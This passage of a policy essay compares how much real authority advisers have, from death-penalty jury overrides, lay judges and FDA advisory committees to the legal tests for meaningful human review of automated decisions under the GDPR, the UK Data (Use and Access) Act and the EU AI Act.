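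The states also counted jurors' votes differently. An Alabama jury needed ten votes to recommend death and seven to recommend life. In Florida a bare majority was enough for death, and a tie counted as life. The Florida Senate's report covers 484 death sentences from appeals decided in the 1990s, and in 205 of them the jury had voted for death by 7 to 5, 8 to 4 or 9 to 3. None of those votes would have been enough for a death recommendation in Alabama. Under Alabama's rule, some of those juries might have moved to life after further deliberation, and a judge who wanted a death sentence would then have had to override them. So part of the contrast between the states arose because a Florida judge who wanted a death sentence could more often get a jury recommendation for it.

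An Alabama judge who overrode a jury's vote for life could have more information than the jurors. In Mario Woodward's case, the jury voted 8 to 4 for life, and the judge sentenced him to death after hearing further evidence about his family that the jurors never heard. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior who is better informed than his adviser ought to overrule him. But if better information had driven Alabama's overrides, they should have held up well afterwards, and many did not. The Equal Justice Initiative's *Despite Jury Verdicts for Life, People in Alabama Still Face Execution* (2026) says that courts have reversed more than a third of override cases because of error. According to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Sentencing Practices and the Death Penalty*, three of the six people exonerated from Alabama's death row had been sentenced by override, whereas overrides accounted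 for about a fifth of the prisoners there in 2011. Six exonerations are too few to prove much, but the pattern has a plausible explanation. Jurors who still have doubts about guilt are more likely to vote for life, so a judge who overrides them may be disregarding those doubts.

### Why the override ended

In *Hurst v. Florida* (2016), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down Florida's death-sentencing system because judges held the formal authority. The Court ruled that a jury, not a judge, must find the facts that a death sentence requires. The "great weight" rule was not enough, because the judge still had to reach an independent judgement. By then, no Florida judge had imposed death against a jury's advice for about 16 years. Juries had considerable practical authority to spare a defendant, but the Court still treated their verdict as only a recommendation.

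Delaware's highest court struck down a similar law later that year, and Alabama abolished the override by statute in April 2017, but not for people already sentenced. In 2026, the Equal Justice Initiative counted 101 people whom Alabama judges had sentenced to death by override, 12 people the state had executed after their juries rejected death, and 25 more who still faced execution. Florida had a few such prisoners too. Its Supreme Court refused relief to one of them, Matthew Marshall, over the objection of Chief Justice Labarga, who called the sentence an injustice that the court should remedy.

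### Lay judges with an equal vote

German criminal courts give lay people much more formal authority than Florida or Alabama gave their juries at sentencing. In the smaller mixed courts, one professional judge sits with two lay judges, and all three vote on guilt and on the sentence. A conviction needs two-thirds of the votes, so the lay judges can convict or acquit against the professional's wishes. In the larger courts, two lay judges sit with two or three professionals, and the lay judges can block a conviction by voting together.

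Lay judges in German criminal courts rarely use their power to change the outcome of a trial. For *Lay Judges in the German Criminal Courts* (1972), Gerhard Casper and Hans Zeisel asked professional judges to report on individual trials, including whether the lay judges had disagreed with them and what happened next. According to these reports, lay judges changed the verdict in a little over 1 per cent of cases and the sentence in about 6 per cent. The figures depend on the professionals' own accounts, and a judge may not notice, or may not admit, that he softened his view to win the lay judges' agreement. The figures would also be low if the lay judges simply agreed with him, as most people would in a clear case of theft.

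However, the procedure gives lay judges little basis for disagreeing with the professionals. The presiding judge has read the file, leads the deliberation and explains the law, while the lay judges usually know only what they hear in the courtroom. A professional also writes the judgment. To protect the lay judges, the law has them vote before the professionals, so they cannot copy the presiding judge's vote, but by then they have usually heard his opinion. It may also matter that a sentence is easier than a verdict to argue about without the file, since someone with no legal training can think that two years is too harsh.

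China's people's assessors are lay members of the court who traditionally had the same vote as a judge. Critics have long complained that they sit with the judges but don't help decide the case. In *Double Whammy* (2016), the legal scholar He Xin traced their weakness to two causes. The assessors lacked the judges' knowledge of the law, as they do in mixed courts anywhere. The courts also controlled the assessors' appointments and work, so an assessor who made trouble could expect fewer cases.

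A 2018 law addressed both problems. It required random selection for most assessors and generally limited them to one five-year term, which gives them less reason to please the court. It also created a panel of three judges and four assessors for certain serious or controversial cases. On these panels, the assessors vote on the facts but may only give opinions on the law. They lost a formal right they had seldom been able to use, but gained a majority on questions where legal training matters less. However, random selection does not address the problem of the file, and assessors on ordinary three-member panels still vote on both fact and law.

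### Committees that decide cases they did not hear

A Chinese court has an adjudication committee made up of its president, vice-presidents and other senior judges. The committee takes difficult or important cases from the panels that heard them, and its decision binds the panel. Lawyers in China complain that the judges who try these cases are not the ones who decide them.

The committee's formal authority is clear, but its practical authority is less so, because it usually learns about the case from a report by the judge who handled it. That judge decides which facts and doubts to include. If the members have no time to look further, they are in the position of the uninformed panel in Aghion and Tirole's model, and will often do best to accept the judge's proposal.

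Many judges seem content with this arrangement. In *Black Hole of Responsibility* (2012), He Xin studied a lower court's committee and concluded that it had become a way for judges and committee members to avoid blame. A judge could send a risky case to the committee, whose members could decide it collectively, so that no individual had to answer for the result. China's revised court law of 2018 makes the panel answerable for the facts it reports and each committee member for their own opinion and vote. It also generally requires the written judgment to disclose the committee's decision and reasons. These rules make it easier to see who decided what, but committee members still judge witnesses they have not seen.

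### Advice that nobody refuses

The Judicial Committee of the Privy Council is the only adviser in this group with complete control. Its members are senior judges who hear the whole appeal and write a full opinion. The monarch has no competing adviser who has studied the case, and could not refuse the advice without causing a constitutional crisis. Until 1966 the committee published only one opinion, because advice to the Crown was supposed to be united. It has allowed dissents since then, and the Crown has kept following the majority.

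Trinidad and Tobago and Mauritius, former colonies that are now republics, still allow appeals to the committee in London, which decides them itself rather than advising the monarch. The same judges therefore have binding power in some appeals and advisory power in others, with no visible difference in whether their conclusions take effect. Countries that no longer wanted the committee's rulings have generally left its jurisdiction, as Canada did in 1949, rather than asking the Crown to reject its advice.

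### The file, the reasons and the price of disagreement

| Body | What it knows of the case | Who writes the reasons | What disagreement costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama's advisory jury | The trial evidence, though the judge may hear more | The judge | The judge risks little by choosing death, and may lose votes by choosing life |
| Florida's advisory jury, from the late 1980s | The same | The judge, for a strict appeal court | The judge who chooses death will probably see the sentence reversed |
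| German lay judges | What they hear in court | A professional judge | A lay judge has to argue with an expert |
| Chinese adjudication committee | Mainly the judge's report | The panel, which must follow the committee | The panel cannot refuse, and gains cover by complying |
| Judicial Committee | The whole appeal | The committee itself | The Crown would face a constitutional crisis |

Whoever knows the file usually also writes the reasons, so it is hard to say how much each contributes. The third factor is easier to isolate because Florida's juries changed in that respect alone. They heard the same kind of evidence in 1995 as in 1985, and the judge still wrote the reasons, but a death sentence imposed over a jury's recommendation of life had become likely to fail on appeal. The rule that a jury's advice deserves great weight had existed throughout, but it began to protect defendants reliably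 only when judges who ignored it were likely to be reversed.

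## When do regulators follow advice they are free to ignore?

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines may be sold in the United States. For difficult decisions it can consult advisory committees, made up mostly of doctors and scientists from outside the agency. The committees cannot approve or block anything. The regulation in FindLaw's *Purpose of proceedings before an advisory committee* gives the head of the FDA "sole discretion" over any matter that a committee considers. Even so, the agency usually does what the committee recommended.

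### How the FDA asks for advice

The agency normally chooses whether to call a meeting and what to ask. Its staff and the drug's maker send the committee members briefing papers and present their evidence, almost always in public. The members discuss it and then vote. FDA's *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008) recommends that they all vote at once, because people who vote in turn may follow those before them. Someone then reads out each member's name and vote. The guidance also recommends that questions have few qualifiers and not lead members towards an answer, and that a chair check with agency officials before holding a vote on something the agency has not asked.

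After the vote the FDA can approve the drug, refuse it, ask for more data or approve it for fewer patients.

### How often the FDA does what its committees recommend

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) studied 376 advisory committee meetings with votes between 2008 and 2015. The FDA departed from the committee's recommendation in 22 per cent of them. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covered prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021 and found that the agency's actions matched 262 of 298 votes, or 88 per cent. The table separates favourable from unfavourable votes. Its first row uses rates from MedCity News' *FDA often goes against advisory committee recommendations when votes are divided* (2019).

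| Votes | FDA followed a favourable vote | FDA followed an unfavourable vote |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs and devices, 2008 to 2015, within a year | 77% | 81% |
| New drugs, 2010 to 2021, within a year | 85% (127 of 149) | 88% (58 of 66) |
| New drugs, 2010 to 2021, by November 2022 | 97% (142 of 147) | 67% (40 of 60) |

The FDA can look stricter or more lenient than its advisers, depending on when its decisions are counted. One year after the votes on new drugs, the agency had not approved 22 that a committee supported and had approved eight that a committee opposed. By November 2022, those figures were five and 20. The later count excludes eight votes that a second vote on the same drug had replaced. The earlier study, *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (Brennan 2019), shows a similar shift over time. The FDA turned down 48 new products after favourable votes but later approved 29 of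 them.

A company may produce better evidence after an unfavourable vote, so an approval years later does not necessarily mean that the FDA ignored its advisers. Among approved drugs, the median time from vote to approval was 74 days when the vote was favourable and 700 days when it was unfavourable. However, the agency rarely asked the committee whether the new evidence had changed its mind.

The two studies differ most on safety measures, such as new warnings or the withdrawal of a product. Zhang and colleagues found disagreement after 13 of 27 votes, and in 12 of those a year passed without the FDA taking a step that its advisers wanted. Daval and colleagues found disagreement after three of 26 votes. They studied only drugs, over different years, and gave the agency until November 2022 to act, so a slow response could still count as agreement.

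In the earlier study, the FDA was more likely to disagree with its committees when the vote was narrow. In 2019, for example, a committee voted 8 to 5 to wait for more trial results on selinexor, a blood cancer drug, and the FDA approved it without waiting. When a committee is divided, the agency can cite respectable experts whichever way it decides. A narrow vote may also mean that the evidence is hard to interpret, in which case the agency would disagree with its advisers more often even if it ignored the vote.

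### Why agreement is not influence

The FDA could often agree with its advisory committees without being influenced by them, because both look at the same trials. Suppose that of 100 drugs, 65 plainly work, 25 plainly do not, and ten are hard to judge. The agency and the committee would agree on the first 90 even if the agency never looked at the committee's vote. If each tossed a coin for the other ten, they would agree on about five more. Their agreement rate would then be about 95 per cent, which is higher than the actual rate.

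Daval and colleagues offer three explanations for the high rate. The advisers may persuade the agency, they may predict what it was going to do anyway, or the agency may organise the meeting to favour the answer it wants. The agency has some influence over the meeting because it writes the questions and brings in temporary members for particular meetings. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* counts 658 temporary members and 657 permanent ones at 88 meetings. The temporary members' recommendations matched the FDA's decisions slightly more often (87.5 per cent against 80.7 per cent), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

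Advisory committees first opposed and later supported six new drugs, and the FDA approved all six after the second vote. The agency may have been waiting for its advisers to change their minds, or better data may have persuaded both.

To detect the committee's influence, we would need to know which way the agency was leaning before the meeting and what it did when the committee disagreed. FDA staff often publish an assessment beforehand, so a study could make this comparison for many drugs. Congressional investigators have already reconstructed most of what happened with one drug.

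### Aducanumab

Aducanumab, which Biogen sold as Aduhelm, is an antibody that removes amyloid plaque from the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. In March 2019 Biogen stopped two large trials after an independent analysis predicted they would fail. It then re-examined the data with the FDA's help. One trial, Study 302, now seemed to show a benefit, while the other, Study 301, did not. *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), a report by the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and on Energy and Commerce, counts at least 115 meetings, calls and substantial email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen in a year.

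The FDA and Biogen also wrote a joint briefing document for the advisory committee, although the FDA's statisticians had doubts about the data. The agency had previously used this format only for cancer drugs on which there was broad agreement. At one point, its staff asked Biogen to move an FDA-drafted paragraph into the company's section.

The committee met in November 2020. According to FDA's *Draft Questions* (2020), members first voted on whether Study 302 gave strong evidence of effectiveness, "viewed independently and without regard for Study 301", the trial that had failed. BioSpace's *FDA Advisory Committee Rejects Biogen’s Alzheimer’s Treatment* reported one yes vote, eight no votes and two uncertain. The last question listed the supporting evidence and asked whether it was reasonable to treat Study 302 as the primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no and one was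 uncertain. Members also accused the agency of bias in how it presented the analyses, according to BioCentury's *Aducanumab panel criticizes FDA as it rebukes Alzheimer’s candidate* (2020).

In April 2021 a council of the FDA's own experts also gave an unfavourable opinion on ordinary approval. Three weeks later the agency told Biogen that it would consider accelerated approval instead. Under this route, a drug for a serious disease can qualify through its effect on a substitute measure, here amyloid plaque, if that effect is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The FDA approved aducanumab on this basis on 7 June 2021.

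Nobody had asked the committee about accelerated approval. Its most relevant vote was on whether there was strong evidence that the drug affected the biology of the disease. Alzheimer Europe's *FDA Advisory Committee does not recommend approval of Aducanumab* gives the result as five yes, none no and six uncertain. But a drug can clear plaque without slowing dementia, and the committee did not vote on whether clearing plaque predicted that benefit.

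The committee may still have had some effect. The agency did not grant the ordinary approval it had been considering, and the accelerated route required Biogen to run another trial. Dunn (2021) wrote in a memo to the committee's chair, *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer’s disease*, that the agency had considered the members' doubts about the conflicting trials before it turned to accelerated approval. Billy Dunn ran the FDA office that had worked with Biogen, so his account is not independent. Senior officials told the congressional investigators that the change came after the internal council's opinion.

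Three committee members resigned, and one called the approval "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history". Some large hospitals and insurers refused to provide or cover the drug. In April 2022 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, limited coverage to patients in approved studies. AJMC (2025) reported that Biogen had envisioned sales of up to $18 billion a year, took in $3 million in 2021, and withdrew the drug in January 2024. The committee's objections reached those who paid for medicines as well as the FDA, but Medicare and the insurers also had the trial results and might have limited or refused coverage without the vote.

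The later inquiries were advisory too. An FDA internal review, finished eight days before the approval, concluded that the joint briefing document had been a mistake in this case. The health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) then examined 24 accelerated approvals. Its report, *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*, identified problems with three, all of which the FDA had approved despite objections from its own reviewers, an advisory committee or both. The inspector general had picked ten of the 24 because people had already complained about them, so the proportion with problems can't be generalized to all accelerated approvals. According to BioCentury's *HHS OIG highlights flaws in three accelerated approvals* (2025), the FDA agreed to keep better records of its dealings with companies but rejected a proposal that would have sent more applications to an internal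 review council.

### A regulator that asks less often

An agency can avoid being seen to ignore advice by not asking for it. Daval and colleagues counted 50 FDA drug committee meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. RAPS's *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval* reports that committees reviewed 59 per cent of the new drugs approved in 2011 and 6 per cent of those approved in 2021. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* interprets this pattern as strategic, with the agency using committees to gain legitimacy and avoiding them before controversial reversals. The counts alone cannot show this, because meetings are expensive and the agency may have stopped holding them for easy cases.

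The FDA held only seven such meetings in 2025 and went against three of the committees' votes, according to analysts at the bank Jefferies quoted in BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. It approved two drugs that committees had opposed and refused one that a committee had supported. From 2020 to 2024, it disagreed with 16 per cent of votes. If that rate had not changed, three or more disagreements in seven votes would still happen by chance about 9 per cent of the time. The fall in the number of meetings is therefore better evidence of a change than the disagreements are.

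George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, said in September 2025 that he did not think committee meetings on individual drugs were needed. He seemed to retreat from this in a later interview and resigned in November. No committee discussed a drug application for nine months after July 2025, according to McKenzie's *First FDA ODAC meeting without Pazdur highlights conceptual challenges with trial*. The gap ended on 30 April 2026, when cancer advisers voted 6 to 3 against one AstraZeneca drug and 7 to 1 for a new use of another.

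Consultants quoted in the same article blamed the gap partly on staff shortages and changes of leadership, which have continued. Gardner (2026), in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*, reported another temporary head of the agency in December. Sutter (2026), in *US FDA Official Lists Adcomm Grievances, Then An ODAC Is Scheduled*, reported an FDA official's complaint that too many committee members do not prepare.

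The FDA still seeks outside advice. In the summer of 2025 it held two "expert panels", on antidepressants in pregnancy and on hormone therapy, which critics called one-sided. In July 2026 an advisory committee narrowly supported wider use of four peptides, in line with the health secretary's agenda but with little evidence that they were safe or effective, according to *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (Fidler, 2026). RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reported that staff had raised concerns about conflicts of interest beforehand. In September the agency began a national search for new committee members (FDA, 2026). More meetings would not necessarily bring more independent advice, because a regulator that chooses its advisers can choose people who agree with it.

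### A committee that the regulator has to consult

The Atomic Energy Act requires the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the main advisory body to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, to review each application to build or operate a nuclear power plant. The commission, which licenses nuclear reactors, appoints up to 15 committee members for four-year terms. The committee's report must be public unless it contains classified information, but the commission does not have to follow the committee's advice.

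In 1956 the committee advised the Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated reactors, that there was too little information to be sure that a reactor planned near Detroit would be safe there. The commission allowed construction anyway and did not publish the advice. Congress learned of this and in 1957 made both the review and the public report compulsory.

The reactor committee also has more control over what it examines. It reviews the whole safety case, often meeting several times with the staff and the applicant, who can change their plans before the committee issues its final letter. In 2020, for example, the committee was concerned that water with too little boron could collect in a small reactor designed by NuScale and restart the nuclear reaction after a shutdown. NuScale altered the design, and the committee then supported it. A count of final decisions would record this as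 agreement, even though the committee's concern had led to a design change.

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the commission to reduce the committee's staff and functions to the minimum the law requires. The committee's licensing reviews were to focus on "truly novel or noteworthy" issues. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so applications for new plants still have to go to the committee. But the order put at risk the work the committee does only under the commission's own rules, such as reviews of licence renewals. It also called for final decisions on new reactors within 18 months, which leaves less time for the kind of exchange that changed NuScale's design.

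### What must a minister show?

A law can also let a decision-maker reject advice but require reasons. English judges worked out what this means in a case about company pensions. Britain's Parliamentary Ombudsman investigates complaints against government departments and can recommend but not order compensation. In 2006 the ombudsman, Ann Abraham, reported on people who had lost pensions when their employers' schemes closed without enough money. She found that official leaflets had misled them about how safe the schemes were. The government rejected this finding, and some of the pensioners went to court.

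In *R (Bradley) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2008), the Court of Appeal held that the ombudsman's findings did not bind the minister. The High Court had treated them as binding unless they were legally flawed. But the Court of Appeal also held that the minister could not reject a finding just because he reasonably disagreed with it. Parliament had given the ombudsman the job of investigating, so the minister needed a reason "other than simply a preference for his own view". He could, for instance, point to evidence that she had missed or a step in her reasoning that did not follow. The court ruled that his reasons for rejecting her finding about official leaflets were not good enough, but it let him reject another finding, about a 2002 decision to loosen the rules on how much money pension schemes had to hold.

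The pensioners got most of their money because the government agreed in December 2007 to raise its assistance to 90 per cent of the pensions that people had built up. The appeal judgment came two months later, so it did not cause the increase. But the government had already lost in the High Court and was under pressure from MPs when it agreed, so the litigation may have helped.

A minister can also accept a finding and refuse the remedy. In 2024 the ombudsman found that the pensions department had been too slow to tell women born in the 1950s that their state pension age was rising, and recommended compensation. The government accepted that the department had been at fault but would not pay. In late 2025 it agreed to reconsider because an old research document had come to light and it had a duty to explain its decision, but in January 2026 it refused again.

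American drug law contains a similar duty. Since 2007 the FDA has had to send each drug with a new active ingredient to an advisory committee before approving it, or summarise in its letter to the company why it did not. The use of committees fell steeply in the following years. Approval letters often meet the requirement with a standard sentence saying that the application raised no significant safety or effectiveness issues. The company has no reason to challenge that explanation because its drug has just been approved, whereas the people who had lost their pensions in *Bradley* could ask a court to examine the minister's reasons.

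## When does the law count human review of an AI decision as real?

FDA committees advise the officials who make the decisions. With AI, the adviser is often a machine, and European law restricts decisions that a machine makes alone. A lender or benefits agency therefore needs to know how much a person has to do before the law counts a decision as human.

If any signature counts as human review, the easiest way to comply is to sign without reviewing. Suppose a lender's software recommends refusing 10,000 loan applications. An employee who studies each one for 15 minutes needs 2,500 hours, while one who clicks "confirm" after ten seconds needs about 28. Both satisfy a literal reading of a law against "solely" automated decisions. But the click leaves applicants worse off than no review at all, because they lose the rights that the law gives to people refused by a machine alone.

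Human review has two roles in data protection law, according to *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the London local-government technology office LOTI and the law firm Shoosmiths. It helps determine whether a decision is "solely automated", and it is a safeguard, since a person refused by a machine can often ask a human to look again. Organisations are most tempted to fake a review in the first role, because it can exempt them from the special rules for solely automated decisions.

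### Article 22 and the token gesture

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even under the contract and consent exceptions, people can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

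Guidance from European privacy regulators, quoted in Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), requires human oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. The word "meaningful" comes from this guidance and does not appear in Article 22. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the British Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) later explained that routine agreement with the system is not enough by itself to make a decision solely automated, but the decision may count as such if reviewers also cannot demonstrate that they have genuinely assessed the system's outputs.

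The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar approach in 2023, in a case about drivers whom Uber had dismissed for suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the software's findings. The court was not persuaded that the review was more than symbolic, because the staff had not spoken to the drivers and Uber had not explained their qualifications. Uber had to prove its review was real, which matters because a dismissed driver has no way of finding out what happened in the company's office. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, also links an €825 million fine on Uber to Article 22.

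### A score that is already the decision

The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a different way around Article 22 in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. A lender refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her her score but would not disclose how it had weighted the factors. It said it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

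The CJEU held that a score can itself be a decision, reading the word broadly enough to include the calculation of someone's creditworthiness. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated, so the remaining question was whether the score affected OQ significantly. The German court had found that banks refused the loan "in almost all cases" when a score was too low. The CJEU concluded that if a score plays a "determining role" in whether someone gets credit, Article 22 prohibits the scoring unless an exception applies.

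The Court also worried about a gap in the law. If the score were only a preparatory step, SCHUFA would not have to explain its method to applicants, and the bank could not explain it because banks generally do not know it.

In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the bank had formal authority and the score had real authority, and the Court attached the legal duties to real authority. A bank clerk's signature therefore does not exempt the credit agency from those duties. But the result depends on a factual finding about how banks behave, as Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out. The Court did not say how often a lender has to follow a score before the score becomes "determining". Frequent agreement also does not prove that a lender relied on the score, just as frequent agreement between the FDA and its committees does not prove that the FDA relied on them.

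It is also unclear how far the ruling applies when one company both calculates the score and makes the decision. The Court's concern about evasion was specific to cases with three parties. With only two, a dispute would more likely be about whether the company's own staff did any real review.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of situations in which solely automated decisions are allowed. The draft would also make clear that automation can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made the decision. That would give companies less need to pretend that a human was involved. The European Parliament and the member states must agree to the proposal, which is separate from the amendments to the AI Act that became law in July 2026. In October 2026 Rijo still described Article 22 as the rule that restricts solely automated decisions.

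### Britain writes "meaningful" into the law

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced its version of Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. The Act does not define "meaningful" any further. With Parliament's approval, ministers can make regulations on what does or does not count as meaningful involvement in particular kinds of case, and they could use these to allow or rule out ten-second reviews.

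The new rules, in force since 5 February 2026, also relax the limits on automated decisions. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Restrictions remain on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. In most other cases an organisation may automate the decision if it informs people and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. An employer therefore has less reason to claim falsely that a manager made the decision, but it can still avoid the work of providing these safeguards by doing so.

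Parliament set the intelligence services a much easier test than most organisations, whose human review counts only if a person had a meaningful part in the decision. An intelligence service's decision counts as entirely automated only if the process has no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". If an officer has that opportunity and never uses it, the decision still does not count as entirely automated.

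The law leaves the details to the regulator, the ICO, which published draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, in March 2026. Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms* summarises the guidance's factors for assessing human review, which include when the reviewer becomes involved, whether she can change the result, and whether she has suitable training and the relevant data. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, the ICO planned to finalise the guidance in the summer. A statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, is not expected to take effect before 2027.

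Many organisations seem not to know whether the law would count their human review as real. The ICO spoke to 30 employers about recruitment software between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many were "likely relying on solely automated decisions", as Chambers reported in *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. Many of the employers had described their software as decision support, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. Thirty employers are too few to estimate how common this is, but the finding shows why a regulator cannot rely on an organisation's own description of its software.

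### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act starts from the design of the system. It applies to high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess claims for public benefits. The company that supplies the system must build it so that the people overseeing it can do the following, as far as is appropriate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected results
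- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop it safely, with a stop button or something similar

The organisation that uses the system must then assign the oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Having a person sign each decision does not release either company from these duties. However, a supplier may avoid the high-risk category if its system performs only a narrow or preparatory task and does not profile people. Such a supplier could argue, as SCHUFA did, that it merely prepares other people's decisions, although credit scores involve profiling.

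The requirement on automation bias is probably the weakest item on the list, because knowing about a bias does not remove it. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted after people were trained and explicitly told to check the machine.

The Act has a stricter rule for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by matching faces in a crowd to a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this rule where it would be disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, which are some of the most likely uses of these systems.

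If two verifiers each catch half of the false matches and make their mistakes independently, a quarter of the false matches get past both. More get through if a bad photograph misleads both verifiers, or if the second trusts the first. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, distinguishes reviewers who work one after the other from reviewers who judge at the same time without seeing each other's answers. The second arrangement keeps the reviewers from influencing each other, though the machine may still influence both.

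None of these duties applies yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the EU has postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

### Twelve mistaken assumptions

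The EDPS paper, which states that it offers no legal interpretation, examines twelve assumptions about human oversight that are often wrong. One is that a decision is not automated if a human supervises it. Police in Durham, England, used a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say but often followed the tool. The paper recommends that organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations presume that the system is deciding and arrange their oversight accordingly. This is more cautious than the legal tests because the organisation would not have to wait for a court to find that the human had no real role in the decision.

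Reviewers also cannot always use the powers they have. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three groups, each of which received a different level of help. Advisers had the formal authority to override the software, as the regulators' guidance requires, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

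Reviewers may also have goals other than making a correct decision. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, software compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax records, and the government sent debt notices based on the differences. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but performance targets rewarded them for the number they issued. The paper adopts four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research. Reviewers need a way to intervene, the relevant information, the freedom to override, and intentions that fit the role. Regulators' tests mostly cover the first three. To check the fourth, a regulator could ask to see the reviewers' targets.

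The examples are all failures, so they do not show how often oversight fails. They are more useful as a list of things to look for. The paper also points out that airports already test luggage screeners with planted errors. Software inserts fictional threats into X-ray images and immediately tells the screeners whether they caught them. A record of such tests would be better evidence of a genuine review than a signature.

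### Should the law review the case or the system?

Ben Green thinks regulation of government algorithms should not start with rules on human oversight. He surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on these algorithms. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely. Green argues that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies expects of them. In his view, the policies give false security because governments adopt algorithms they would not otherwise trust, believing that somebody will catch the errors.

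Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again. The court insisted that judges keep their discretion, and upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that judges have no reason to use a score that isn't allowed to change any sentence, and that if it is allowed to, the court should have examined its quality more closely.

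Green also objects to treating frequent overrides as a good sign. He says that if an algorithm needs many corrections, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

Human oversight can also shift blame for an AI system's errors onto the people who use it. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" detective work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green argues that the people who chose the system should be held accountable for it.

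His alternative has two stages. In the first, an agency must justify its use of an algorithm in writing. Some uses would be banned. For others, the agency would have to show that the algorithm is trustworthy and suits the decision, and the more a decision depends on individual judgement, the smaller the algorithm's role should be. If the agency plans to rely on human oversight, it must show in experiments that people can oversee the algorithm, ideally testing lay volunteers first and then practitioners. In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the justification and must approve it before the agency can use the algorithm. One model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval for surveillance technology.

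This gives the decision to people who can reject the whole system. But a city council may also become a rubber stamp, since it depends on a report by the agency seeking approval. The requirement for experimental evidence helps if the council is willing to refuse when the evidence is poor.

A stronger reply is that individual review protects people whose circumstances could not be foreseen when the system was approved. A council can learn that a benefits system is right 99 per cent of the time, but it cannot know in advance that one claimant will miss a deadline because she is in hospital. Green agrees that some cases are hard to classify in advance, and would have people alone make decisions that need a lot of discretion when the algorithm is untrustworthy. But he objects that a right to review afterwards puts the burden on people who have already been harmed, many of whom will not know how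 to ask for it.

Much of Green's evidence comes from experiments in which people try to improve on an algorithm's prediction. A reviewer who hears from the claimant has a better chance of succeeding, because she may learn a fact the algorithm lacked. European guidance quoted by the ICO reflects this by requiring a reviewer to consider "any additional information provided by the data subject". Extra information does not guarantee a better decision, however. Judges know more about defendants than risk tools do but, according to Green, still tend to override the tools in harmful ways.

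Suppose an approved system wrongly refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them ask for a review, and the reviewers correct 80 of those cases. The right to a review is worth keeping because it helped those 80 people when the council's approval did not. But 920 people are still without money they are owed, so the promise of human review would have been a poor reason to approve the system.

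## How often do human reviewers change an algorithm's decision about a person?

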